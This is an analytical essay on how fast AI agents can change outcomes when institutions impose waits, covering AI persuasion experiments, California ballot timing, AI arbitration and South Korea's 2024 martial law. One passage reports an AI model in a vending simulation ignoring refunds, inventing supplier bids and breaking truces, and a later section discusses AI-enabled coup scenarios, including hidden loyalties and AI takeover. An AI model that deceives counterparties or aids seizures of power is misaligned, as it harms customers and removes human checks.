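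The larger costs of waiting usually fall on the business or client. Luna's shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna would cover 13 months of rent if it were spent on nothing else. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a visit by the news site SFGate, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Andon Labs says it runs the shop to study agents, not to make a profit, and without a human manager for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the loss Luna caused. But the shop still owes rent while Luna waits for customers. The supplier in the contract case also has to wait for its money, even if its lawyer costs very little.

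An agent also cannot always learn quickly from a slow business. In May, two weeks after the Stockholm café began trading under Mona, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented it as a success. Six months later, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. The difference would make sense if the early customers came out of curiosity, as they may have, but only months of trading could show whether they would return.

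The agent can also make a mistake each time it resumes work after a wait. If it handles each of the 200 messages in the contract case correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of finishing without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. These figures assume that errors are independent, and most errors would be minor or easy to correct. But someone has to notice them, and a firm that runs a thousand cases at once because waiting costs so little will have 200,000 messages to check, about 200 of which would be handled wrongly even at 99.9%.

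An agent that can wait at little cost may also have a reason not to answer. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six runs of the competitive vending test, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. It also invented competing bids when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents. Losing track of time doesn't explain these failures. The simulation let Opus 5 keep the money if it stayed silent. Outside a simulation, a customer who gets no refund can dispute the payment, warn others or sue, but a person with a $20 claim will often give up before an agent that can wait indefinitely at almost no cost.

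## Public opinion: minutes of persuasion and years of change

A majority of voters can change a law without the consent of any particular opponent. Persuading one voter takes minutes, but persuading a country can take decades, as it did with same-sex marriage in the United States, where support rose by 44 percentage points between 1996 and 2022. An AI agent can talk to a million people at once. Whether that could shorten decades to weeks depends on how far a conversation moves people, how long the effect lasts, how many people agree to talk and when they next vote.

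### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics by text with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

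The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Information about the person's views and background added less than a point. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and using a second model to choose the most persuasive one. So a campaign doesn't need a model with a forty-hour horizon to hold a nine-minute conversation, though it might need one to plan months of campaigning.

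A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

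| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved agreement by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

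Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Faster writing helps a persuader who has someone's attention for only a quarter of an hour, but it hardly helps the supplier in the contract case, who spends the time waiting for the court.

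In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when no more than £1 is at stake.

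### After a month, and after ten

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Until 2026, the longest follow-up of this kind was at two months, in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 paper on arguing people out of conspiracy beliefs. They called the reduction in belief durable, but the result may not carry over to politics, because someone who learns that a claim is false has less reason to go back to it than someone who has heard one side of an argument about taxes.

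In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their comparison of AI and human persuaders, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

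The effect doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 60% of what was left disappeared every month, as in the first month of the 2025 study, only about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found about a seventh. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the shift fades quickly and a small part lasts. The researchers argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by participants telling them what they wanted to hear.

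After a chat ends, other people and the news continue to influence the person who had it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes chatting with a bot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. A week later, the first group still felt about 0.15 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than the second. The paper contrasts this small effect with attitudes that people have built up over years and that the media presumably reinforce every day.

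Repeated conversations might work better. Suppose someone has one persuasive chat a month, each chat adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. After several months, the person would be about nine points from their original view just before each new chat, and the chats would take less than three hours a year. But nobody has shown that the effects add up in this way, and a person who has already heard the best arguments may not move much further. *Talk2AI* (2026) has released records of 770 Italians who talked with AI in four waves, which should help researchers test whether the effects accumulate.

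### Forty-four points in twenty-six years

Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, an average of 1.7 points a year. At that rate, a gain equal to the AI's 12.9 points would take about seven and a half years, but this doesn't establish that a 14-minute chat accomplishes as much as those years did.

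Gallup's points measure the share of people who support a law, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' points measure how strongly people agree, on average, on a scale. Moving everyone from 20 to 33 on that scale would be a 13-point gain but might not produce any new supporters. The AI did convert many opponents immediately, so the experimental effect doesn't come only from people who shifted slightly without changing sides. But a fairer comparison with a 26-year trend would use the effect that remained after ten months, which is less than two points.

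The trend has also reversed, with support down to 65% in May 2026. Democrats' views have not changed since 2022, but Republican support has fallen from 55% to 37%, and independents have moved by six points. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, though a poll can't establish that they caused it. The 18-point fall among Republicans took about four years, much faster than the long rise before it. Public opinion can therefore move quickly within a group, perhaps because people take their lead from politicians and one another.

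Same-sex marriage became legal across the United States before public support for it peaked. Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* recounts that the Supreme Court established it nationwide in 2015 and that Congress added protection in the Respect for Marriage Act of 2022. The later fall in support has not undone either so far. Even if a campaign had persuaded the public in a week, a court or legislature would still have had to act, and the resulting law could have survived a later loss of public support.

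### What a million conversations at once can compress

A campaign that uses AI can hold many conversations at once, so it is no longer limited by the size of its staff. A million 14-minute conversations take about 233,000 hours. A thousand canvassers talking for eight hours a day without a break would need 29 days, while copies of an AI model could do it in an evening, with enough computing power. The campaign can also test many arguments on small groups at once and learn within hours which ones work immediately, but it has to wait a month to learn which effects last that long.

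Nor can it make a million people sit down to talk. Let *a* be the share of voters who take part, *e* the average immediate shift among them in points of agreement, and *r* the share of that shift remaining on the day of the vote. The average shift across all voters is

Δ = a · e · r

Suppose 5% of voters take part and *e* is 12.9 points, as in the follow-up sample. The table is based on 40% of the effect remaining after one month and 15% after ten months.

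| When the conversations take place | *r* | Average shift across all voters, points |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the vote | 1 | 0.65 |
| One month before | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Ten months before | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Even 5% may be optimistic, because the experiments paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues say that getting people's voluntary attention is perhaps the most important obstacle to persuasion outside a survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) use simulations to estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect from comparing the price of an AI conversation with a canvasser's wages.

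The immediate shift, *e*, is also smaller for candidates than for policies. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat for about six minutes with a bot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump supporters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this is a larger effect than the average political advertisement has, and that about a third of it lasted a month.

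Field experiments on real campaigns are less encouraging. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 such experiments and added nine new ones. In both sets, contact from a campaign had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Some early contact did seem to work, but the effect wore off by election day, according to Mother Jones's account of the paper. The experiments show that persuasion measured soon after contact can be a poor guide to votes. They don't prove that a chatbot would fail, because they predate conversational AI and mostly tested weaker messages.

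Trust may decline as people get used to persuasive bots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings cut AI's persuasive effect by 48% across its experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. They also note that all the persuaders in their own study were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a doctor may be more convincing than a stranger who offers many facts, and running more copies of an AI doesn't shorten the years it takes to get to know someone.

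A real campaign also faces an opponent. In the experiments, one side gets 14 minutes and the other gets none, which rarely happens during an election. If both sides use equally persuasive models on the same voters, many of the effects should cancel out, and either side can expose the other's false claims. An actor that controls a popular chatbot might avoid both problems. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the actor wouldn't have to find an audience and could decide which positions the model argues for. Then *a* could be far above 5%, and the conversations could continue for years.

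### Sixteen months to change a law in California

Californians can write a law themselves and put it to a vote. An initiative for an ordinary statute needs 546,651 valid signatures, or 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022. The dates below for the November 2026 election come from Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California* and the California Secretary of State's *General Election* calendar. The dates up to the filing of signatures are those the state suggests for a measure that needs only a sample check of its signatures.

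| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Campaign requests an official title | 13 August 2025 |
| Attorney general issues the title and signature collection begins | 17 October 2025 |
| Campaign files its signatures | 17 April 2026 |
| Last day to qualify for the ballot | 25 June 2026 |
| Counties begin mailing ballots by | 5 October 2026 |
| Election day | 3 November 2026 |
| State certifies the result | 11 December 2026 |

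Under the state constitution (Justia, *California Constitution*), an approved statute takes effect on the fifth day after the state files the official vote count. If that happens on 11 December, the whole process takes 490 days. The campaign can speed up only the six months it spends collecting signatures. The other 308 days go to public review, writing the title, checking signatures, the run-up to the vote and counting. By the formula for the limit on speed, instant signature collection would make the process about 1.6 times as fast.

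AI could plausibly help campaigns collect signatures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found sizeable effects on political behaviour, which includes signing petitions. A large surplus of signatures also saves time. If a sample suggests that the valid total is between 95% and 110% of the requirement, counties have to check every signature, and the state advises campaigns that may need this full check to start three months earlier. Above 110%, the measure qualifies on the sample alone.

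But finishing signature collection early wouldn't bring the vote forward. Since 2011, initiatives have appeared only on statewide general election ballots, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. A campaign that collected its signatures in a day could start six months later but would face the voters on the same date. One that missed the June 2026 deadline by a day would have to wait until November 2028, more than 28 months. The Legislature can call a special election, as it did for Proposition 50, but even a campaign with a million persuasive agents would need legislators to agree to one. Governments make a different kind of decision in a political crisis and can act much faster.

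### When half a point is enough

A campaign can sometimes win by shifting opinion by much less than 44 points. About 10.9 million Californians voted for governor in 2022. Suppose a measure with the same turnout is heading for defeat by 50.5% to 49.5%. It will pass if 55,000 voters change sides. At the costs Chen and colleagues estimate, AI could persuade that many for between $2.6 million and $4 million, compared with $5.5 million by traditional methods. So AI makes a close vote cheaper to win, but a well-funded campaign could already have paid to persuade that many voters without it.

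Timing could matter more than the discount. Kalla and Broockman's average of zero includes some successes. In a brief on the research, they describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting these groups gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the organisation's usual methods, and follow-up studies found that the groups remained persuadable until election day. At that rate, winning 55,000 votes would take nearly a million conversations. Holding them all in the final week, at 14 minutes each, would take about 4,000 canvassers talking for eight hours a day. An AI could hold the same conversations that week without canvassers, leaving the effect little time to fade.

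The final week is also too short for much rebuttal, so a campaign that relied on false claims might win before anyone corrected them. But the calculation assumes that an AI converts voters as well as Working America's canvassers did with their best targets, and that nearly a million people respond to it in the busiest week of the campaign. Californians may also have been voting by mail for four weeks by then, and persuading people who have already mailed their ballots won't change their votes. If everyone expects a close race, the opponents have the same reason to save their agents for the final week.

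If the measure passes, the statute stays in force even though most of the persuasion will have worn off by the following summer. Opponents who want to repeal it by initiative have to wait for the next general election, two years later. A brief change of opinion can therefore have a lasting legal effect if it coincides with a close vote. An AI campaign can choose when to talk to voters but has little control over whether the vote will be close enough for those conversations to decide it.

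## When the waiting shrinks: arbitration, emergency orders and South Korea's martial law

A campaign has to wait for a ballot two years away, however quickly it can persuade people. Other institutions move fast when both parties want them to, or when someone urgently needs a decision. Arbitrators settle some disputes within weeks, and in December 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law less than three hours after the president declared it. When waits are shorter, work makes up a larger share of the elapsed time, so faster work can cut that time by far more than the 6% possible in the contract case.

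### Shorter waits by payment or agreement

An American inventor who doesn't want to wait 22 months for a first response can pay the patent office extra for priority examination. Paying moves the application up the queue but doesn't speed up the examiner's reading, so the time the inventor saves is added to other applicants' waits. In the single-clerk model used earlier for courts, suppose that a tenth of filers pay to go first and that the clerk finishes each filing before starting another. If the clerk is busy 85% of the time, the average wait falls from 5.7 days to 0.9 for those who pay and rises to 6.2 for everyone else. The average across all filers stays at 5.7 days, as it would if everyone paid.

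Arbitration takes a dispute out of the court's queue. The parties agree, usually in their original contract, that a private arbitrator will decide any dispute between them and that the decision, called an award, will be binding. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit, has also offered an AI arbitrator. The system takes only two-party construction disputes in which both sides have opted in and want a decision based on documents, without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

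The parties submit their documents and check the AI's summaries of them. The AI then identifies the issues and analyses the case, and the parties can correct that analysis too. Finally, a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft award, changes it if necessary and issues it. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. *The AI Arbitrator*, a guide by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls the system a supervised workflow for a narrow set of cases.

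Estimates of the time saved vary. Before the launch, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, projected that cases would take 25% to 30% less time and cost the parties 30% to 50% less, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). The association's product page, AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, claims 20% to 25% less time and 35% to 45% less cost. *International Arbitration*, by the law firm Akin Gump, repeats the 20% to 25% figure but also gives a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40% to 50%. The association is selling the service, so its percentages need an outside check. But it makes sense that the claimed saving in cost is larger than the saving in time, because AI cuts the hours the parties pay for more than it cuts the waits, and the new process adds two rounds of checking by the parties.

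Even on the higher figure, AI saves about a month, much less than choosing arbitration over a court. Federal courts in North Carolina take roughly 550 days to decide a case on written filings, compared with about 67 for a documents-only arbitration without AI. Some of that difference must come from the cases, since parties tend to send small and simple disputes to documents-only arbitration. But a supplier in a hurry would still do better with an arbitration clause in the contract than with a faster AI for a lawsuit.

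The supplier has to get that clause before the dispute starts, because a customer who profits from delay has no reason to agree to anything faster afterwards. If the customer loses and still refuses to pay, the supplier has to ask a court to enforce the award, which means waiting for a judge.

### An order by tomorrow morning

Courts can also act within a day. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which forbids someone to do a particular thing, before the other side has replied. The applicant has to show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. Such an order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension, and the other side can ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice. A longer restraint requires a preliminary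 injunction, which the judge can grant only after the other side has been notified and which the other side can appeal at once. The lawsuit itself then continues at the usual pace.

The judge can decide so quickly because the order is provisional. A mistaken order does damage for about two weeks, and the applicant normally has to put up money to cover the opponent's losses. Few cases qualify, because the threatened harm must be something a later judgment couldn't repair, such as the demolition of a building. The supplier's case doesn't qualify, since a later judgment with interest would make up for the late payment.

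Suppose residents want to stop a demolition. A lawyer needs 16 hours to prepare the request, and the judge rules eight hours after receiving it. Waiting makes up a third of the 24 hours, so faster preparation can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 3, compared with 1.06 for the contract case. An AI that worked ten times faster than the lawyer would cut the total to 9.6 hours. If the demolition crew were due in 12 hours, the judge would then rule before it arrived.

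But the lawyer has to check the draft. If that takes four hours, the total rises to 13.6 hours and the ruling comes too late. An ordinary lawsuit leaves weeks for such checks. An agent's reliability, like its speed, matters most in an emergency, when the residents' lawyer has to choose between filing a request she hasn't properly read and filing it after the crew has arrived.

### The night of 3 December 2024

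South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had been fighting for months with the opposition-controlled National Assembly. According to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, the constitution allows the president to declare martial law in an emergency but requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members ask him to. The Assembly has 300 members, so the opposition needed 151 votes, and members had to get into the building to cast them.

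The times below come from Reuters, an Associated Press account in Newsday, the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun and *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The sources differ by a few minutes on some events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23–10:29 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:46 p.m. | An air-control colonel first refuses to let army helicopters cross Seoul |
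| 10:57 p.m. | The Assembly's gates close, and police block them |
| About 11:15 p.m. | Lawmakers start to converge on the building |
| 11:28 p.m. | The military announces a ban on political activity |
| 11:40 p.m. | The first helicopters land behind the Assembly |
| About midnight | More than 150 lawmakers have reached parliament |
| 12:35 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
| 12:54 a.m. | Helicopters leave a base outside Seoul with more special forces |
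| 1:02 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to lift martial law |
| About 2:00 a.m. | The last troops leave the compound |
| 4:20–4:30 a.m. | Yoon accepts the vote, and his cabinet lifts martial law |

The colonel, Kim Moon-sang, refused three times because the helicopter units would not say clearly why they wanted to cross the city. According to I-CONnect, this delayed them by 40 minutes. Otherwise they could have landed at about 11 p.m., before most lawmakers had set out, and the first troops would have had two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes. Nobody can know whether the troops would have used the extra time to stop the vote. The second group boarded slowly, and one pilot asked why the troops still weren't getting on. Reuters puts the last landing at 1:18 a.m., so the reinforcements probably arrived about a quarter of an hour after the vote.

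Meanwhile, lawmakers climbed the Assembly's walls. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his drive there and asked the public to come help. According to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025), thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers climb over, while several officers hesitated or refused to advance. Yoon had also sent troops to the election commission, where some soldiers went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles instead of seizing the servers, according to a lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024). All seven members of the military counterintelligence command's legal office objected to the seizure.

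Other soldiers and police obeyed orders. Police shut the Assembly's gates, and special forces broke windows to get inside. According to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the court later found that troops at the election commission had taken staff members' phones and photographed the computer system. The court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

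The vote alone did not guarantee an end to martial law. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In 2024 troops began leaving the building within minutes of the vote, more than three hours before Yoon accepted it. A military official has testified that Yoon wanted them to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. If the commanders on the spot had followed that order, soldiers would have been in the chamber even though the lawmakers had passed a valid resolution.

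The vote came about 153 minutes after the declaration. An hour was 39% of that time, but it is only about 0.004% of the 1,026 days that the supplier waits for a trial. Work filled nearly all of the time that night, but most of it was physical work that AI could not do, such as crossing the city, climbing a wall or getting troops onto a helicopter. AI might have alerted lawmakers sooner, but drafting the motion faster would have gained them very little, because they still had to reach the chamber to vote on it.

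AI could have made more difference before the declaration. According to prosecutors' indictment of the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, Yoon had met him and military commanders about ten times since March 2024 to discuss martial law. An AI with a long task horizon might have helped the planners during those nine months, whereas everyone else had only one night to use AI in response. But people brought into a secret plan may object to it. A commander testified that the previous defence minister objected when Yoon raised the idea over dinner that March. Kim replaced him in September.

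### Two years in the courts

Settling the legal consequences has taken far longer than ending martial law did.

| Event | Date | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly impeaches Yoon, which suspends his powers | 14 December 2024 | 11 |
| The Constitutional Court removes him from office | 4 April 2025 | 122 |
| Voters elect Lee Jae-myung president | 3 June 2025 | 182 |
| A district court sentences Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection | 19 February 2026 | 443 |
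| The Supreme Court upholds a seven-year sentence for related offences | 9 July 2026 | 583 |
| The Seoul High Court is due to rule on the insurrection appeal | 26 January 2027 | 784 |

The impeachment took two attempts because Yoon's party boycotted the first vote, leaving it short of a quorum. The Constitutional Court then heard 16 witnesses over 11 hearings and deliberated for 38 days after arguments ended, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unanimous Decision by Constitutional Court Justices*. The court took 111 days to reach a decision, which was quick for a court but still long for a case about a night that millions of people had watched live.

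The criminal trials are slower. Yoon and his wife face 14 criminal charges, some unrelated to martial law, and courts have issued final rulings in only three of the cases, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which cites the Korea Herald. The seven-year sentence covers bypassing the cabinet, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). On the main charge, The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports that prosecutors consider the life sentence too lenient. Yoon maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

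This slowness did not keep Yoon in power, because impeachment suspended him on the day of the vote, much as a restraining order stops a demolition. The Constitutional Court could then take its time. The High Court's decision in January 2027 won't change who governs South Korea. A faster legal team for either side might have shortened the hearings a little, but the Assembly had already made the urgent decision to suspend him.

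The delay is harder on the officers who had to choose that night. The Defence Ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun became known for telling his unit not to cross the Seogang Bridge towards the Assembly. Special prosecutors have since indicted him. They argue that his actions cannot count as refusing orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that they suspect him of passing on the order to send troops. An officer may have a few minutes to judge whether an order is lawful, and then wait years to learn whether the courts agree. AI could quickly give him a legal opinion, but it couldn't tell him what a court will decide in two years, or protect him if he refuses.

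### When nobody is there to refuse

Kim Moon-sang could delay the helicopters because the army needed his approval. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make such people unnecessary. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems could do this work better than the best human experts, a small group could do without most of them. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument, the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

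Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and the ministries then adopt in good faith. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or their cyberattacks. The first two would remove the delays that gave lawmakers time in Seoul. Soldiers can delay an order by stalling or block it indefinitely by refusing, and replacing everyone who could do so would remove that limit on speed.

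*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a similar worry without a coup or a plotter. People control a state partly by voting and partly because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep them reasonably content. Each replacement of people with AI can look sensible on its own because the AI is cheaper or better. But if AI takes over more of that work, the state needs its citizens less, and their votes may become harder to enforce against whoever controls the AI.

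The speed formula suggests one reason why it might happen. Suppose the human arbitrator's review in a construction case takes five days. In a 67-day case, that is 7% of the time, and few people would bother to cut it. If AI reduced everything else to one day, the review would take five of the six days, and anyone in a hurry would want to drop it. As AI speeds up the other steps, each human check accounts for a larger share of the delay. The American Arbitration Association has kept its human arbitrator so far, and parties who distrust the AI can stay with the ordinary procedure, but citizens can't opt out of a government in the same way.

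Human participation is far from reliable as a protection, which weakens both arguments a little. It did not stop the president who ignored the Assembly in 1952, and in 2024 many soldiers and police obeyed at first. Replacing them with AI would still be a serious loss, because it would remove a safeguard that did work in 2024.

The scenario requires systems that surpass top experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, so a forty-hour horizon on software tasks is no evidence that it is close. Replacing people also takes time. An army has to buy an AI system, test it and change its rules before the system can approve a flight, and officers, legislators and voters can object at each stage. They would have years to resist, rather than a single night. This argument is weaker against a hidden loyalty, which nobody would know to object to, or against Kulveit and colleagues' gradual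 version, in which no single purchase seems worth fighting over.

A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objects that someone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI completely, because no people would be left to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else, because an attempt would make an AI takeover easier.

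I think the strongest objection is that an AI in a government post need not obey whoever gives the orders. Kim Moon-sang's rule was to refuse clearance when a flight's purpose was unclear. An automated system with the same rule would also have turned the helicopters away, with no career at risk. Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers and governments to forbid AI systems to assist in coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and spread access to the most capable ones. But a president who can't change a colonel's conscience at 10:46 at night might be able to have a system's instructions rewritten. A law could deliberately restore a wait by requiring parliament or a court to consent before anyone changed those instructions.

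## How well agents do legal work and work without quick feedback

Comparing the 339 hours of a contract case with a forty-hour horizon assumes that an agent handles legal work as well as it handles software. But no program can score a legal brief the way METR's scorers check code, and a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. An agent's horizon in law could therefore be much shorter than forty hours, even without court delays.

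### Horizons outside software

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for the same trend in nine existing benchmarks. It estimated horizons from AI models' published scores and the time people need for each task.

| Kind of work | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, maths contests | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
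| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found no kind of work in which growth in AI task horizons was clearly slower than exponential, which gives some reason to expect a similar trend in law. But the comparison leaves out law and barely covers management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real ones, because developers can train a model on anything that takes little effort to run and score. Benchmark designers may also choose subjects in which they expect progress soon.

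If law lagged software by a factor of 50, as computer use did, a forty-hour horizon in software would mean a 48-minute horizon in law. That would be long enough for a routine letter but not for a trial stage, which takes 142.5 hours. But the cause of the lag in computer use may not apply to law. In one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, and an agent can draft a motion without using a mouse. Any lag in law would more likely come from the difficulty of telling good work from bad.

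METR's shortcut can convert a score on a legal benchmark into a horizon. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of a task's length multiplies an agent's odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose each task in a benchmark takes lawyers two hours and an agent gets a quarter of them right, so its odds of failure are three to one. At that rate, shortening the tasks to about 34 minutes would make the odds even, so 34 minutes is the agent's 50% horizon. For software, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of METR's full calculation, and usually within 25%.

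A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the AI, and METR found cases where length makes little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Answering a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. In legal work, a $500,000 dispute may be no harder than a $5,000 one, and a week of sorting documents may be easier for an agent than an hour of deciding whether to settle. If length predicts difficulty poorly in some part of legal work, a plain success rate is more informative than a horizon.

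### Real assignments at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks come with full instructions, which busy colleagues often don't give. OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete tasks from its own researchers. The tasks involve AI research rather than law, and OpenAI is assessing its own products. But they are real assignments, including any gaps in the researchers' instructions, so they resemble what a law firm would delegate more closely than METR's tasks do.

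OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The horizons in the other two rows come from drawing METR's curve through those rates, with all the tasks in each band placed at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
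| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This curve is drawn through only two points, so its fit can't be tested, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the two bands. The estimates suggest that the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The curve became flatter because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. An agent can therefore improve quickly on work it used to fail while remaining unreliable on short tasks.

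In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique of AI forecasts, Ramez Naam concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while horizons extrapolated from METR's data would be 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure matches the 16 minutes in the table partly by luck, because his figure allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools, and the table's does not. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

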